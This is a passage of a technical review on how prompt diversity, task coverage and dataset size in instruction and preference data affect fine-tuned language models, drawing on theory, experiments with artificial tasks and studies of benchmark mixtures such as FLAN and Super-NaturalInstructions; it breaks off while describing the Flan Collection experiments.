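# Prompt diversity, task coverage and dataset size in instruction and preference data

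## What instruction and preference datasets contain, and how breadth differs from size

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on web pages, books and code, teaches a language model to continue any passage, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B has to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with much smaller collections of prompts, each paired with a good response or with several responses that someone has compared. Anyone who pays for such a collection has to decide how wide a range of requests it should cover, and how far size can substitute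 for range.

### Prompts, tasks and the two kinds of dataset

A prompt is the input a model receives, which can be a question, an instruction, or a conversation up to the point where the model must reply. "Summarise this email in two sentences", followed by the email, is a prompt. A task is a kind of request that many prompts share, such as summarising, translating or judging the mood of a tweet. If two people paste different emails after the same instruction, they have sent two prompts for the same task.

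The number of tasks in a dataset depends on how finely they are divided. Natural Instructions, a public collection that *ADAPT* (2025) uses to study training mixtures, has roughly 1,600 tasks in 76 task types, so its breadth could be given as either number. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI sorted customers' prompts into just ten use cases (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). One of these, "generation", includes both a story about a bear at the beach and a Facebook advert aimed at parents.

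An instruction dataset pairs prompts with responses for the model to imitate. People wrote most of the early ones; stronger models now write most of them. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on these pairs. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, as Lambert explains, so the model is not trained to write users' questions. It learns which response goes with which prompt, and a new prompt teaches it something only to the extent that it would not already have given that response.

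A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which response is better. Its classic use is to train a reward model, which scores responses. Developers then use the scores to steer further training of the assistant or to pick the best of several answers. They can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

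Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has an instruction dataset of 2,152,112 examples and a preference dataset of 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the data. The instruction examples include 302,406 from WildChat (a collection of real chatbot conversations), 186,345 on Python algorithms, 136,833 on following precise constraints and 227,579 on tool use (where the model calls outside software). The preference dataset has entries for the chat, Python and constraint prompts but none for tool use, so despite its size it leaves out a whole kind of request.

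### How a reward model learns from a pair

A reward model usually begins as a language model whose last layer developers replace with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap into a probability, and the loss on one pair is

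loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary. Response A has two sentences, response B fills a page, and the judge picks A. If the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.20, because the loss depends only on the gap.

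The slope of this loss gives a first reason to expect breadth to matter. The strength of the push to widen the gap equals one minus the probability, so it is 0.18 when the model already ranks the pair correctly by 1.5 and 0.82 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Once a reward model has learnt to rank pairs about overlong email summaries correctly, the hundredth such pair changes it little. A pair from an unfamiliar kind of prompt may change it more, because the model may still rank that pair badly wrong. But models generalise, so it may already rank the new pair correctly, and the formula doesn't show how often that happens.

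### Five ways to count one dataset

The "size" of a dataset can mean the number of examples, distinct prompts, distinct tasks, responses per prompt, or tokens. These counts can differ widely within the same dataset. Volume is the number of examples or preference pairs, regardless of what they contain.

A company wants an assistant for its support staff and settles on five tasks: summarising a complaint, translating a reply, rating urgency, extracting the order details and softening the tone. Staff write 25 requests for each task and make ten versions of every request by swapping names, dates and products. A large model then writes eight responses to each prompt, averaging 150 tokens each.

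| What the company counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 |
| Requests that differ in substance | 125 |
| Distinct prompts | 1,250 |
| Examples (eight responses per prompt) | 10,000 |
| Response tokens | 1,500,000 |

Every row describes the same file. Most of the 1,250 prompts are near-duplicates, which ask for almost the same thing in different words, so a search for exact copies would miss them. If staff ranked the eight responses to each prompt, each ranking would yield 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and the company could report 35,000 preference pairs without adding any prompts.

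A dataset can contain several examples built from one prompt or instruction. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 training prompts and asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts overall. When they shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step, and averaging their losses, stopped the overfitting. So 36 pairs from one prompt were clearly less useful than 36 from different prompts, though part of the problem was repeated responses, since each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs. For the instruction data, some labellers wrote one instruction with several example queries and answers, and the team built several training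 examples from it.

Current datasets can contain more examples than unique prompts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model that reuses Olmo 3's preference prompts, notes that a minority of them repeat. Each repeat gets newly generated responses, which gives those prompts extra weight. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 5,323 unique prompts, 10,461 distinct responses and four annotations per item in MultiPref, a smaller preference dataset. For reasoning data, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that sampling several answers to each question could enlarge a source at least sixteenfold without adding questions.

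Token count is another measure of size, and it can differ widely between datasets with similar numbers of examples. Lambert puts Alpaca, an instruction dataset from 2023, at 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 both have over a million examples, but Tülu 3 has about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion, twenty times as many, because its responses contain long chains of reasoning.

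### Diversity and coverage

Prompt diversity is how much the prompts in a dataset differ from one another, by some stated measure. Coverage is how much of a stated target range of prompts or tasks the dataset contains. Only coverage requires a target, and a dataset can do well on either measure while doing badly on the other. For example, a thousand prompts about refunds are not diverse, but they may cover nearly every request a refund desk's chatbot will receive.

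FLAN and T0 compile public language-processing benchmarks across many tasks, with written instructions added. In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the resulting models with a baseline trained on some 13,000 prompts, most written by labellers and the rest sent in by customers. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the baseline's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8%. Benchmarks lean towards tasks that software can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

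Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the public datasets were "not sufficiently diverse" to help on their customers' prompts. Most of that shortfall is better described as poor coverage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because labellers wrote the baseline's responses while FLAN and T0 took theirs from benchmark answers, so style changed along with subject. It does show that having some 75 times as many examples, over a wide spread of tasks, did not make up for using examples unsuited to those prompts.

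Coverage can only be judged against a target, such as the source dataset or the tasks users bring to the model. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measure how well a subset represents the larger dataset it came from. They convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. They then group the embeddings into clusters and compare each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the whole. A subset can match its source perfectly on this measure while both lack something users ask for every day. Lambert advises that the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will face. Coverage of those tasks is harder to measure because developers must first know what people will ask.

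### Where the next unit of effort goes

A team adding a small amount of data can broaden the dataset with a kind of prompt it lacks or add more examples of a kind it already has. Which helps more can depend on the dataset's size. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent instruction-tuned model and that returns diminish quickly after that, so a result at 10,000 examples may not hold at two million. The better choice can also depend on the test. Many researchers use held-out tasks, which they keep out of training to see whether the model generalises. Extra breadth may improve results on those tasks without improving them on tasks the model was trained on.

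A fixed-budget experiment holds the number of examples or labels constant while changing their composition. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to maths problems from a pool of 11,000 questions. Using all 11,000 questions with five solutions each gives 55,000 training items, as does using an eighth of the questions with forty solutions each, so any difference between the two reward models comes from how the budget was split. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) fixes the number of instructions and, in separate runs, varies their coverage and the amount of information in each one.

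The budget's unit also needs to be stated. *ADAPT* fixes the number of training tokens, so a task doesn't get more training just because its answers are long. Neither the number of examples nor the number of tokens measures financial cost very well, because another response to an existing prompt takes some computing time, whereas a new kind of prompt requires a user or writer to think of it.

A fair test of prompt diversity must keep response quality constant while the prompts change. To do this, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, collected 117,000 prompts from open datasets and replaced the original responses with new ones from a single model. They then built training sets of exactly 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples, ranging from the least to the most diverse their methods could produce.

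Questions also vary in quality, which is harder to fix. Guha and colleagues ranked sources of questions by how well a model did after training on 31,600 examples from each, and found that mixing the best one or two sources gave better results than mixing the best eight or sixteen. However, each source they added ranked below those already in the mix, and the differences between sources were large. Average scores on coding tests ranged from 7.0 to 27.5 depending on the source of code questions. Variety therefore did not make up for weaker questions, but the experiment did not test whether it helps when the questions are equally good.

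The usefulness of preference data also depends on how accurate its labels are. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second person would have chosen differently on more than a quarter of comparisons. A wrong label can affect training more than a right one. When the reward model correctly favours a response by 1.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.18 if the label is right and 0.82, in the opposite direction, if it is wrong. Unfamiliar prompts may well be harder to judge, in which case a broader dataset would have noisier labels, and its prompts would look less useful than they are. The money spent on broadening a dataset could instead pay for second opinions on existing pairs, as was done for MultiPref.

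### What each kind of evidence can show

Few studies meet all these conditions, and researchers have come at the question by several routes.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and artificial tasks | Prove results, or train models on invented tasks whose structure they know | Real requests do not divide so neatly |
| Controlled training runs | Train the same model on datasets that differ in composition | The cost limits runs to a few models and sizes, and new prompts bring new responses with them |
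| Correlation studies | Measure the diversity of many datasets and compare it with the scores of the resulting models | Something else may raise both |
| Selection contests | Choose small subsets by competing rules and train on each | A rule may win through quality or length, and the result depends on the pool |
| Dataset audits | Count the repeats and categories in existing data | Nobody trains a model, so the effect on behaviour is a guess |
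| Transfer tests | Try reward models on prompts unlike their training data | A failure does not prove that broader data would have prevented it |
| Cases from deployed models | Trace a released model's fault to prompts missing from its training | Each is a single case, picked after the fact, and developers rarely change one thing at a time |

Correlations are the easiest of these to over-interpret. Across six pairings of model and dataset, Pandia and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 between how far a subset departed from its source and the accuracy of the model trained on it, but they left the question of cause to future work. Li and colleagues found that response length could also explain their results, since average length correlated with model scores at 0.73, more strongly than any diversity measure they tried. Correlations alone could not separate the two effects,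 so they built new training sets in which every response was close to 500 tokens long and only the range of tokens in the responses varied. Scores still rose with diversity.

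## Theory and experiments on artificial tasks

Researchers who invent their own tasks have more control than Li and colleagues had with real prompts, because they know how many tasks exist and how they relate to each other. Proofs and experiments on artificial tasks can therefore show when and why breadth matters, although the exact numbers apply only to the invented tasks.

### How much variety a random sample contains

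Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose every prompt belongs to one type, and a prompt drawn at random has probability pᵢ of belonging to type i. The chance that n independent draws all miss that type is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of types in the sample is

Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ]

A hypothetical chatbot receives 1,000 types of prompt. Ten common types make up 90% of the traffic, at 9% each. The other 990 split the remaining 10% equally, so each accounts for about one prompt in 10,000.

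| How the developer collects examples | Common types reached | Rare types reached | Share of traffic that belongs to a type in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random draws | 10 | about 95 | 91% |
| 10,000 random draws | 10 | about 630 | 96% |
| 100,000 random draws | 10 | about 990 | almost 100% |
| One deliberate example per type (1,000 in all) | 10 | 990 | 100% |

The first 1,000 draws yield about 90 examples of each common type but cover fewer than a tenth of the rare types. After 10,000 draws, the developer has about 900 examples of each common type and is still missing about 360 rare ones. The expected number of missing types falls below one only after about 68,000 random draws. Most of this shortfall comes from the skew. If all 1,000 types were equally common, the first 1,000 draws would cover about 632 of them.

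Deliberate collection seems to take far less effort, but it requires a list of the types, and developers usually discover the rare ones by reading many logged prompts. The gain also depends on how the developer scores the assistant. The first thousand draws cover about 105 of the 1,000 types, but those types make up 91% of traffic. Deliberate collection can therefore add little to a score weighted by traffic, and much more to one that weights every type equally.

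The calculation treats the types as unrelated and one example as enough to learn each one. A real model may handle an unseen type because it resembles a familiar one, and may need dozens of examples to learn another.

### The task-diversity bound

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyze how much training on other tasks can help a learner with a new one. They assume that in every task, a shared representation h turns the input into a short list of features, and a task-specific function f turns those features into an answer. For customer emails, the features might include topic, tone and urgency, which different tasks would use in different ways.

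The learner gets n examples from each of t training tasks and uses them to estimate h. It then gets m examples of the new task, from which it fits a new f. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its error on the new task exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

(1/ν) · √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ) + √( C(F) / m )

C(H) measures how complex the shared representation may be, and C(F) does the same for the task-specific functions. The total amount of training data is n·t. Task diversity, ν (nu), measures how well the training tasks cover the features a new task might need.

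The first term is the error caused by an imperfect representation. It shrinks as data volume grows, but it is divided by ν, so poor coverage makes it larger. The second term is the error from learning the new task even with the right representation, and more data on other tasks does not reduce it.

If each task is a weighted sum of the features, ν reflects how strongly the training tasks, on average, use the direction they use least (formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weights). Suppose there are two features and each task uses only one of them. If half the tasks use each feature, ν is 0.5. If 99 in 100 use the first, ν falls to 0.01 and the factor 1/ν rises from 2 to 100. Because the error falls only with the square root of the number of examples per task, a developer would need 2,500 times as many to bring the first term back to its old value. If no task uses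 the second feature, ν is zero and the bound is infinite however many examples there are.

This last case is a real failure, not an artifact of the formula. The learner observes only the answers to the training tasks, not the representation itself. If none of those tasks uses a feature, a representation that gets the feature right and one that gets it wrong fit the data equally well, and adding more examples of the same tasks doesn't help distinguish them.

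A reward model can have a similar problem, because it learns only from the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, one of which is factual accuracy. If the two responses in every training pair are equally accurate, accuracy cancels out of the difference and its weight has no effect on the loss. Adding more pairs of this kind doesn't help the model learn that weight.

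Once the tasks span the features, the number of examples matters again. In a bound that Maurer and colleagues published in 2016, the inherited error fell only with the number of training tasks, so more examples per task did not reduce it on a new task. Tripuraneni and colleagues found this unsatisfying because most successful applications use many examples from only a few tasks. They assumed that the tasks are diverse and share one distribution of inputs, and proved a bound in which the error falls with the total number of examples across all training tasks.

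If the data budget n·t is fixed, raising t increases the numerator of the first term in their formula. Adding tasks therefore improves the bound only if it raises ν enough to offset having less data per task.

The bound is limited as a guide to instruction data because its second term assumes that the learner trains on m examples of the new task, whereas a chatbot usually gets an instruction and no training examples. The bound is also an upper limit, so a low but non-zero ν does not prove that a model will do badly.

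Later theorists have relaxed some of the assumptions but still require diversity. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) allows the inputs to differ from task to task, but the training tasks must still carry information about the target. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, studied cases where the task-specific part is more complex than a weighted sum. With weighted sums, a learner needs at least as many tasks as features. With even a one-layer neural network instead, the number can grow as 2 to the power of the number of features, which is about a million for 20 features. They also proved that training on simple tasks can prepare a representation for more complicated ones, and showed that one task with many outputs can replace many tasks, so the number of tasks again depends on how tasks are defined.

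### From memorising tasks to solving new ones

The bound applies to a learner that finds the best fit to its data. Experiments are needed to tell whether transformers, the kind of network behind language models, behave that way. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested small transformers on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

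Each prompt contained up to 16 worked examples. Each example paired eight numbers with an answer, their weighted sum plus some noise. The eight hidden weights defined the task. The researchers trained the model on a fixed set of M tasks, then tested it on tasks with new weights.

Two ideal strategies served as benchmarks. A memoriser, which is optimal on the training tasks, assumes that the hidden weights are one of the M sets from training and blends the sets that best fit the examples. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal on new tasks, estimates the weights from the prompt without using those sets.

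With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memoriser and did poorly on new tasks. Above that number it began to beat the memoriser on new tasks, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression. All these runs used 128 million training prompts, so the amount of training data stayed the same as the number of tasks grew.

Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data while keeping the tasks the same. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model further from ridge regression, making it worse suited to new tasks. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and extra data brought the model closer to ridge regression. More examples of familiar tasks can therefore hurt or help performance on unfamiliar ones, depending on how many tasks the dataset has.

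The turning point fell to between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller model, and roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of hidden weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights in the network, lowered it but also made the predictions worse. Spanning alone cannot explain its size. Eight sets of weights pointing in different directions already span an eight-dimensional space, but the transformers kept memorising even with far more training tasks than that.

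Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved what happens at the other extreme, when a model trains on an unlimited supply of tasks that all lie within one limited region. Their proof covers a simplified, single-layer transformer on the same kind of regression problem. If a new task lies within the span of the training tasks, the error falls to the level of the noise as the prompts grow longer, even when the new task is a blend that had no chance of appearing in training. If the new tasks tilt out of the span by an angle θ, an error of

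q · sin²θ

remains however many examples the prompt contains, where q is the number of dimensions that the training tasks span. With 12 dimensions and a tilt of 30 degrees, the leftover error is 3. A model that always answered zero would score 12, and at 90 degrees the trained model does no better than that. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small GPT-2 model, so the limit is not peculiar to the simplified network.

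When the amount of training data is fixed, each added task leaves fewer examples for the others, which makes it harder to tell whether a result comes from the number of tasks or the number of examples per task. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tried to separate these effects, using random rules for generating sequences of six symbols as tasks. A few main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a pool of minor tasks shared the other 10%. The model switched from memorising to generalising at about 150 minor tasks. When they instead kept each minor task's share constant as they added tasks, the model was still memorising at 256 minor tasks, the most they could test this way.

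Yan and colleagues conclude that the switch happens because each task gets less data, not because there are more tasks. One of their own runs suggests that the number of tasks matters too. It had 1,024 minor tasks, each with the same share of the data as it would have had among 128 in the original series. In that series, 128 tasks is just short of the switching point, but the model trained on 1,024 clearly generalised. The comparison is confounded, though, because minor tasks made up 80% of the data in the larger run.

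### Rewriting strings of letters

Regression tasks have no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from examples. *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025) uses an artificial task with instructions. Each instruction is a rule such as aa→bac, which means that the model should replace the first "aa" in a string with "bac", so "caaba" becomes "cbacba". Three versions from 2024, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *ONLY-IF*, describe the same experiments, and some of the details appear only in those.

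Each model was a small six-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch on exactly a million examples, so a dataset with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each, and one with 100,000 rules had ten of each. The test set had 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule.

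Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about where between those numbers the change happens. In the first version, they place a sharp transition at around 400 rules, but a page later they give 500 for the same experiment. In the 2025 version, they give the minimum as 300 in one passage and 500 in another. They are consistent only about the outer limits, with failure below 300 rules and success from 1,000.

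In a harder variant, some rules did not apply to the string, and the model had to return it unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged, because they had learned the one behaviour that all the rules had in common. With about 400 or more rules, they could tell when to apply a rule, and it made little difference whether 10% or 50% of the examples required no change.

Because the budget was constant, each rule also appeared thousands of times more often in training when there were few rules than when there were many. The result therefore has the confound that Yan and colleagues tried to remove, and heavy repetition may have encouraged memorising. It is still sound practical advice for a team with a fixed budget, since such a team can't add rules without having fewer examples of each.

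Real datasets are rarely so even, so Zhang and colleagues kept the total at a million examples but let some rules appear far more often than others. Even a strong skew did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the skew became severe.

They explain the drop by saying that the model hardly sees rules that make up less than 0.1% of the data, which leaves it with fewer than 500 useful rules. But 0.1% of a million is 1,000 examples, and models learned well from evenly balanced datasets with ten examples per rule. More likely, a few rules took up most of the training, so the model in effect trained on a small set of rules. Either way, the number of rules in a dataset can overstate its breadth when a few of them dominate, as in the chatbot example.

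Variety in the strings mattered as well as variety in the rules. In another test, Zhang and colleagues controlled how many times the pattern to be replaced occurred in each training string, then tested the models on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. The table gives accuracy on new rules.

| Occurrences of the pattern in training strings | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
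| 10 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Training on 1,000 rules with mixed strings worked better than training on 2,000 rules with any single kind of string. The number of tasks alone does not explain this, because the mixed strings add variety to the prompts within each task.

### Which tasks, as well as how many

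A dataset can contain thousands of rules and still be narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by restricting the rules to families of patterns. Every letter repeats in one family ("aaabbbccc"), a block repeats in another ("abcabc"), and a block alternates with its mirror image in a third ("abccbaabc"). More repetitions make a family narrower. The researchers trained models on highly repetitive rules and tested them on less repetitive ones.

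Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on a single family could apply new rules with the same amount of repetition, but always had zero accuracy on less repetitive rules. Combining the first two families did not help. When all three were combined, models trained on 500 rules still failed, but those trained on 5,000 could apply rules with no restriction with high accuracy. This is the clearest evidence in the string experiments that coverage matters separately from the number of tasks, though it does not explain why the third family made the difference.

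The benefit of training on more tasks sometimes comes from a single task. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as adding, multiplying and reversing digits. They then gave each model twenty examples of a new task, which was to find the number that comes before a given one. The model trained on four tasks got 0.3% of the answers right, and the one trained on eight got 72%.

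Most of the jump came from one of the added tasks, finding the number that comes after. Removing it from the set of eight cut accuracy to 17%. The 16-task model, which also trained on it, reached only 21%. Every model had the same total amount of training, so this one got half as much on each task as the eight-task model. Doubling its training made up that difference but raised accuracy only to 36%. These averages come from three runs each and vary by more than ten points in places, but including the related task makes a much larger difference. Training on related tasks did not always help. The eight-task model got 8% on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and 0% on sorting lists, again after twenty examples.

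Breadth had a more general effect on the models' internal representations. Meng and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict from the models' internal states properties that the models had never trained on. For whole numbers, the share of variation that the formula explained rose from 20% with one training task to 37% with sixteen. In parallel tasks about list orderings, it rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight and then levelled off. An untrained network scored about 22% on the ordering tasks, so training on one task had added nothing. Better internal representations did not guarantee better performance. On the ordering tasks, after twenty examples, models with sixteen training tasks outperformed models trained from scratch only when both used the same learning rate.

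### What carries over to pretrained models

All the models in these experiments started with random weights and were trained only on their artificial tasks. Developers use instruction and preference datasets to fine-tune models that have already been pretrained on much of the web. Zhang and colleagues explain that the string test is useless for pretrained models because most of them can replace one string with another before any fine-tuning.

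Zhang and colleagues therefore made the task harder. A pretrained model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. The training set always had 40,000 examples, and the rule did not apply in 40% of them. With few distinct instructions, the model handled only the cases where the rule did not apply and failed to replace and encrypt, as the small models had. Training on more instructions fixed this failure. At 9,000 instructions, removing half the examples evenly did no harm, whereas an uneven cut of the same size hurt performance on new instructions.

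The researchers also tested algebra, a task closer to reasoning. The model received a rule, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and a long expression, and had to find the part that fitted the rule and rewrite it. In ((2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)²)³ + log(5t), for example, it had to match 2x + 5 to a and 3y − 6 to b. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, another pretrained model, on 50,000 examples and varied the number of rules.

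| Rules in training | Examples per rule | Accuracy on new rules, simpler expressions | Accuracy on new rules, more deeply nested expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 1,250 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

With the amount of training data held constant, more rules helped in algebra, as they had in string replacement. Mistral needed only ten algebra rules to apply new ones correctly in at least a third of cases, while the small GPT-2 models could not apply new string rules even after training on 200. Pretraining is the obvious explanation, since Mistral's included a great deal of algebra, but the difference between the tasks may also contribute.

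In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to specialise in certain rules and apply them to more deeply nested expressions than it had seen in training. Mixing in examples of other rules helped, up to a point. With the proportions fixed, increasing the number of other rules from 5 to 40 raised accuracy from about 0.07 to about 0.35. When they varied the proportions instead, the middle one of three mixtures did best, with an accuracy of 0.40 against 0.19 and 0.26 for the other two.

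The task-diversity bound suggests why fine-tuning a pretrained model needs less breadth. If pretraining has already produced a good representation, the fine-tuning tasks don't have to span every feature, and the model mostly has to learn how to use the features it already has. An experiment by Yan and colleagues fits this account. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with 20 examples of tasks that were unlikely to appear in its training text. Without any fine-tuning, it correctly wrote a word twice in a row 73% of the time and capitalised a word's last letter 53% of the time. On ordinary tasks it scored between 60% (antonyms) and 97% (past tenses).

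The figures of 300 rules and 16,384 regression tasks are therefore not suitable targets for an instruction dataset. Even in the artificial settings, they varied with model size, task difficulty and input variety. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, so a developer would not know when a dataset had reached such a target.

The dangers of narrow and skewed data are more likely to carry over, because Zhang and colleagues saw both again in Llama 2. If a model did not learn a behaviour in pretraining, it will not learn it from more examples that never require it. Whether this holds for preference data is less certain, since none of these experiments trained a reward model. Real instructions also overlap and vary in quality in ways that letter strings do not. Zhang and colleagues listed the lack of real instruction data as a limitation in the first version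 of their paper, and later trained models on code and general-purpose mixtures.

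## Training runs that vary the range of tasks in real instruction data

FLAN, T0 and most other instruction datasets of 2021 and 2022 are collections of existing benchmarks. Each benchmark counted as one or a few tasks, so researchers could train the same model on eight tasks or eight hundred and compare the results. Newer datasets mix conversation, code and mathematics and have no agreed list of tasks. Experiments on them usually swap one data source for another, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in scores.

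### Adding benchmark tasks

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) turned 62 datasets into instructions to make FLAN. The paper grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension, and counted a dataset as held out only if training excluded its whole cluster. This is stricter than leaving out one dataset, because training on one set of film reviews would help with another.

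They then held out three task clusters: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from memory, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each new cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven.

Every model trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, so the gain did not come from longer training. But the number of different examples grew as clusters were added, because each dataset could supply up to 30,000. Wei and colleagues also added the clusters in only one order, from most tasks to fewest, and sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had come first.

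Training on many tasks was not enough without instructions describing each task. When the researchers trained on the same datasets without instructions, or with only a dataset's name in front of each input, held-out scores were much lower.

Fine-tuning on the FLAN tasks raised scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Later work only partly supports this pattern. Other researchers soon got large held-out gains from models with three billion parameters or fewer, using many more tasks, so this kind of fine-tuning does not always hurt small models.

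*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Its collection has 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. The English experiments trained models on up to 757 tasks and tested them on 119 tasks of other types, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched a reference answer. A model with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2 before any instruction training and 62.0 after it. A model trained directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each, scored 74.3, so training on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between 30.2 and 74.3.

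The scaling experiments used a model with three billion parameters. Its score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. It scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, another 2.3 points would require 757 more tasks. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64, although the average task in the collection has 3,106.

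Adding tasks also adds examples, so neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they make a good case for breadth. If examples beyond the 64th didn't improve the score, the examples that came with new tasks probably helped because the tasks were new. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 48.0 with 757 tasks, almost the same as the larger model with 128.

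The figure of 64 applies only to performance on tasks outside the training data. Training a model to do one particular job well usually takes more examples of that job. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which covers 30 tasks, accuracy on the trained task tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples, though on some tasks it rose sharply after only 50.

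Repeatedly training on narrow data can also damage other abilities. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-8B, an open model, trained on 5,000 or more examples of a support task. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as word limits, fell from 0.73 after two passes over the data to 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores declined in this way for about half the combinations of model and task.

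Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, raised the number of tasks to 1,836. They used the training data from Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, but trained five sizes of a much smaller model, T5. They trained each size on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the full set. Every subset included the same eight tasks, which the researchers used to check how well the models maintained their performance on tasks seen in training. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not in the training data.

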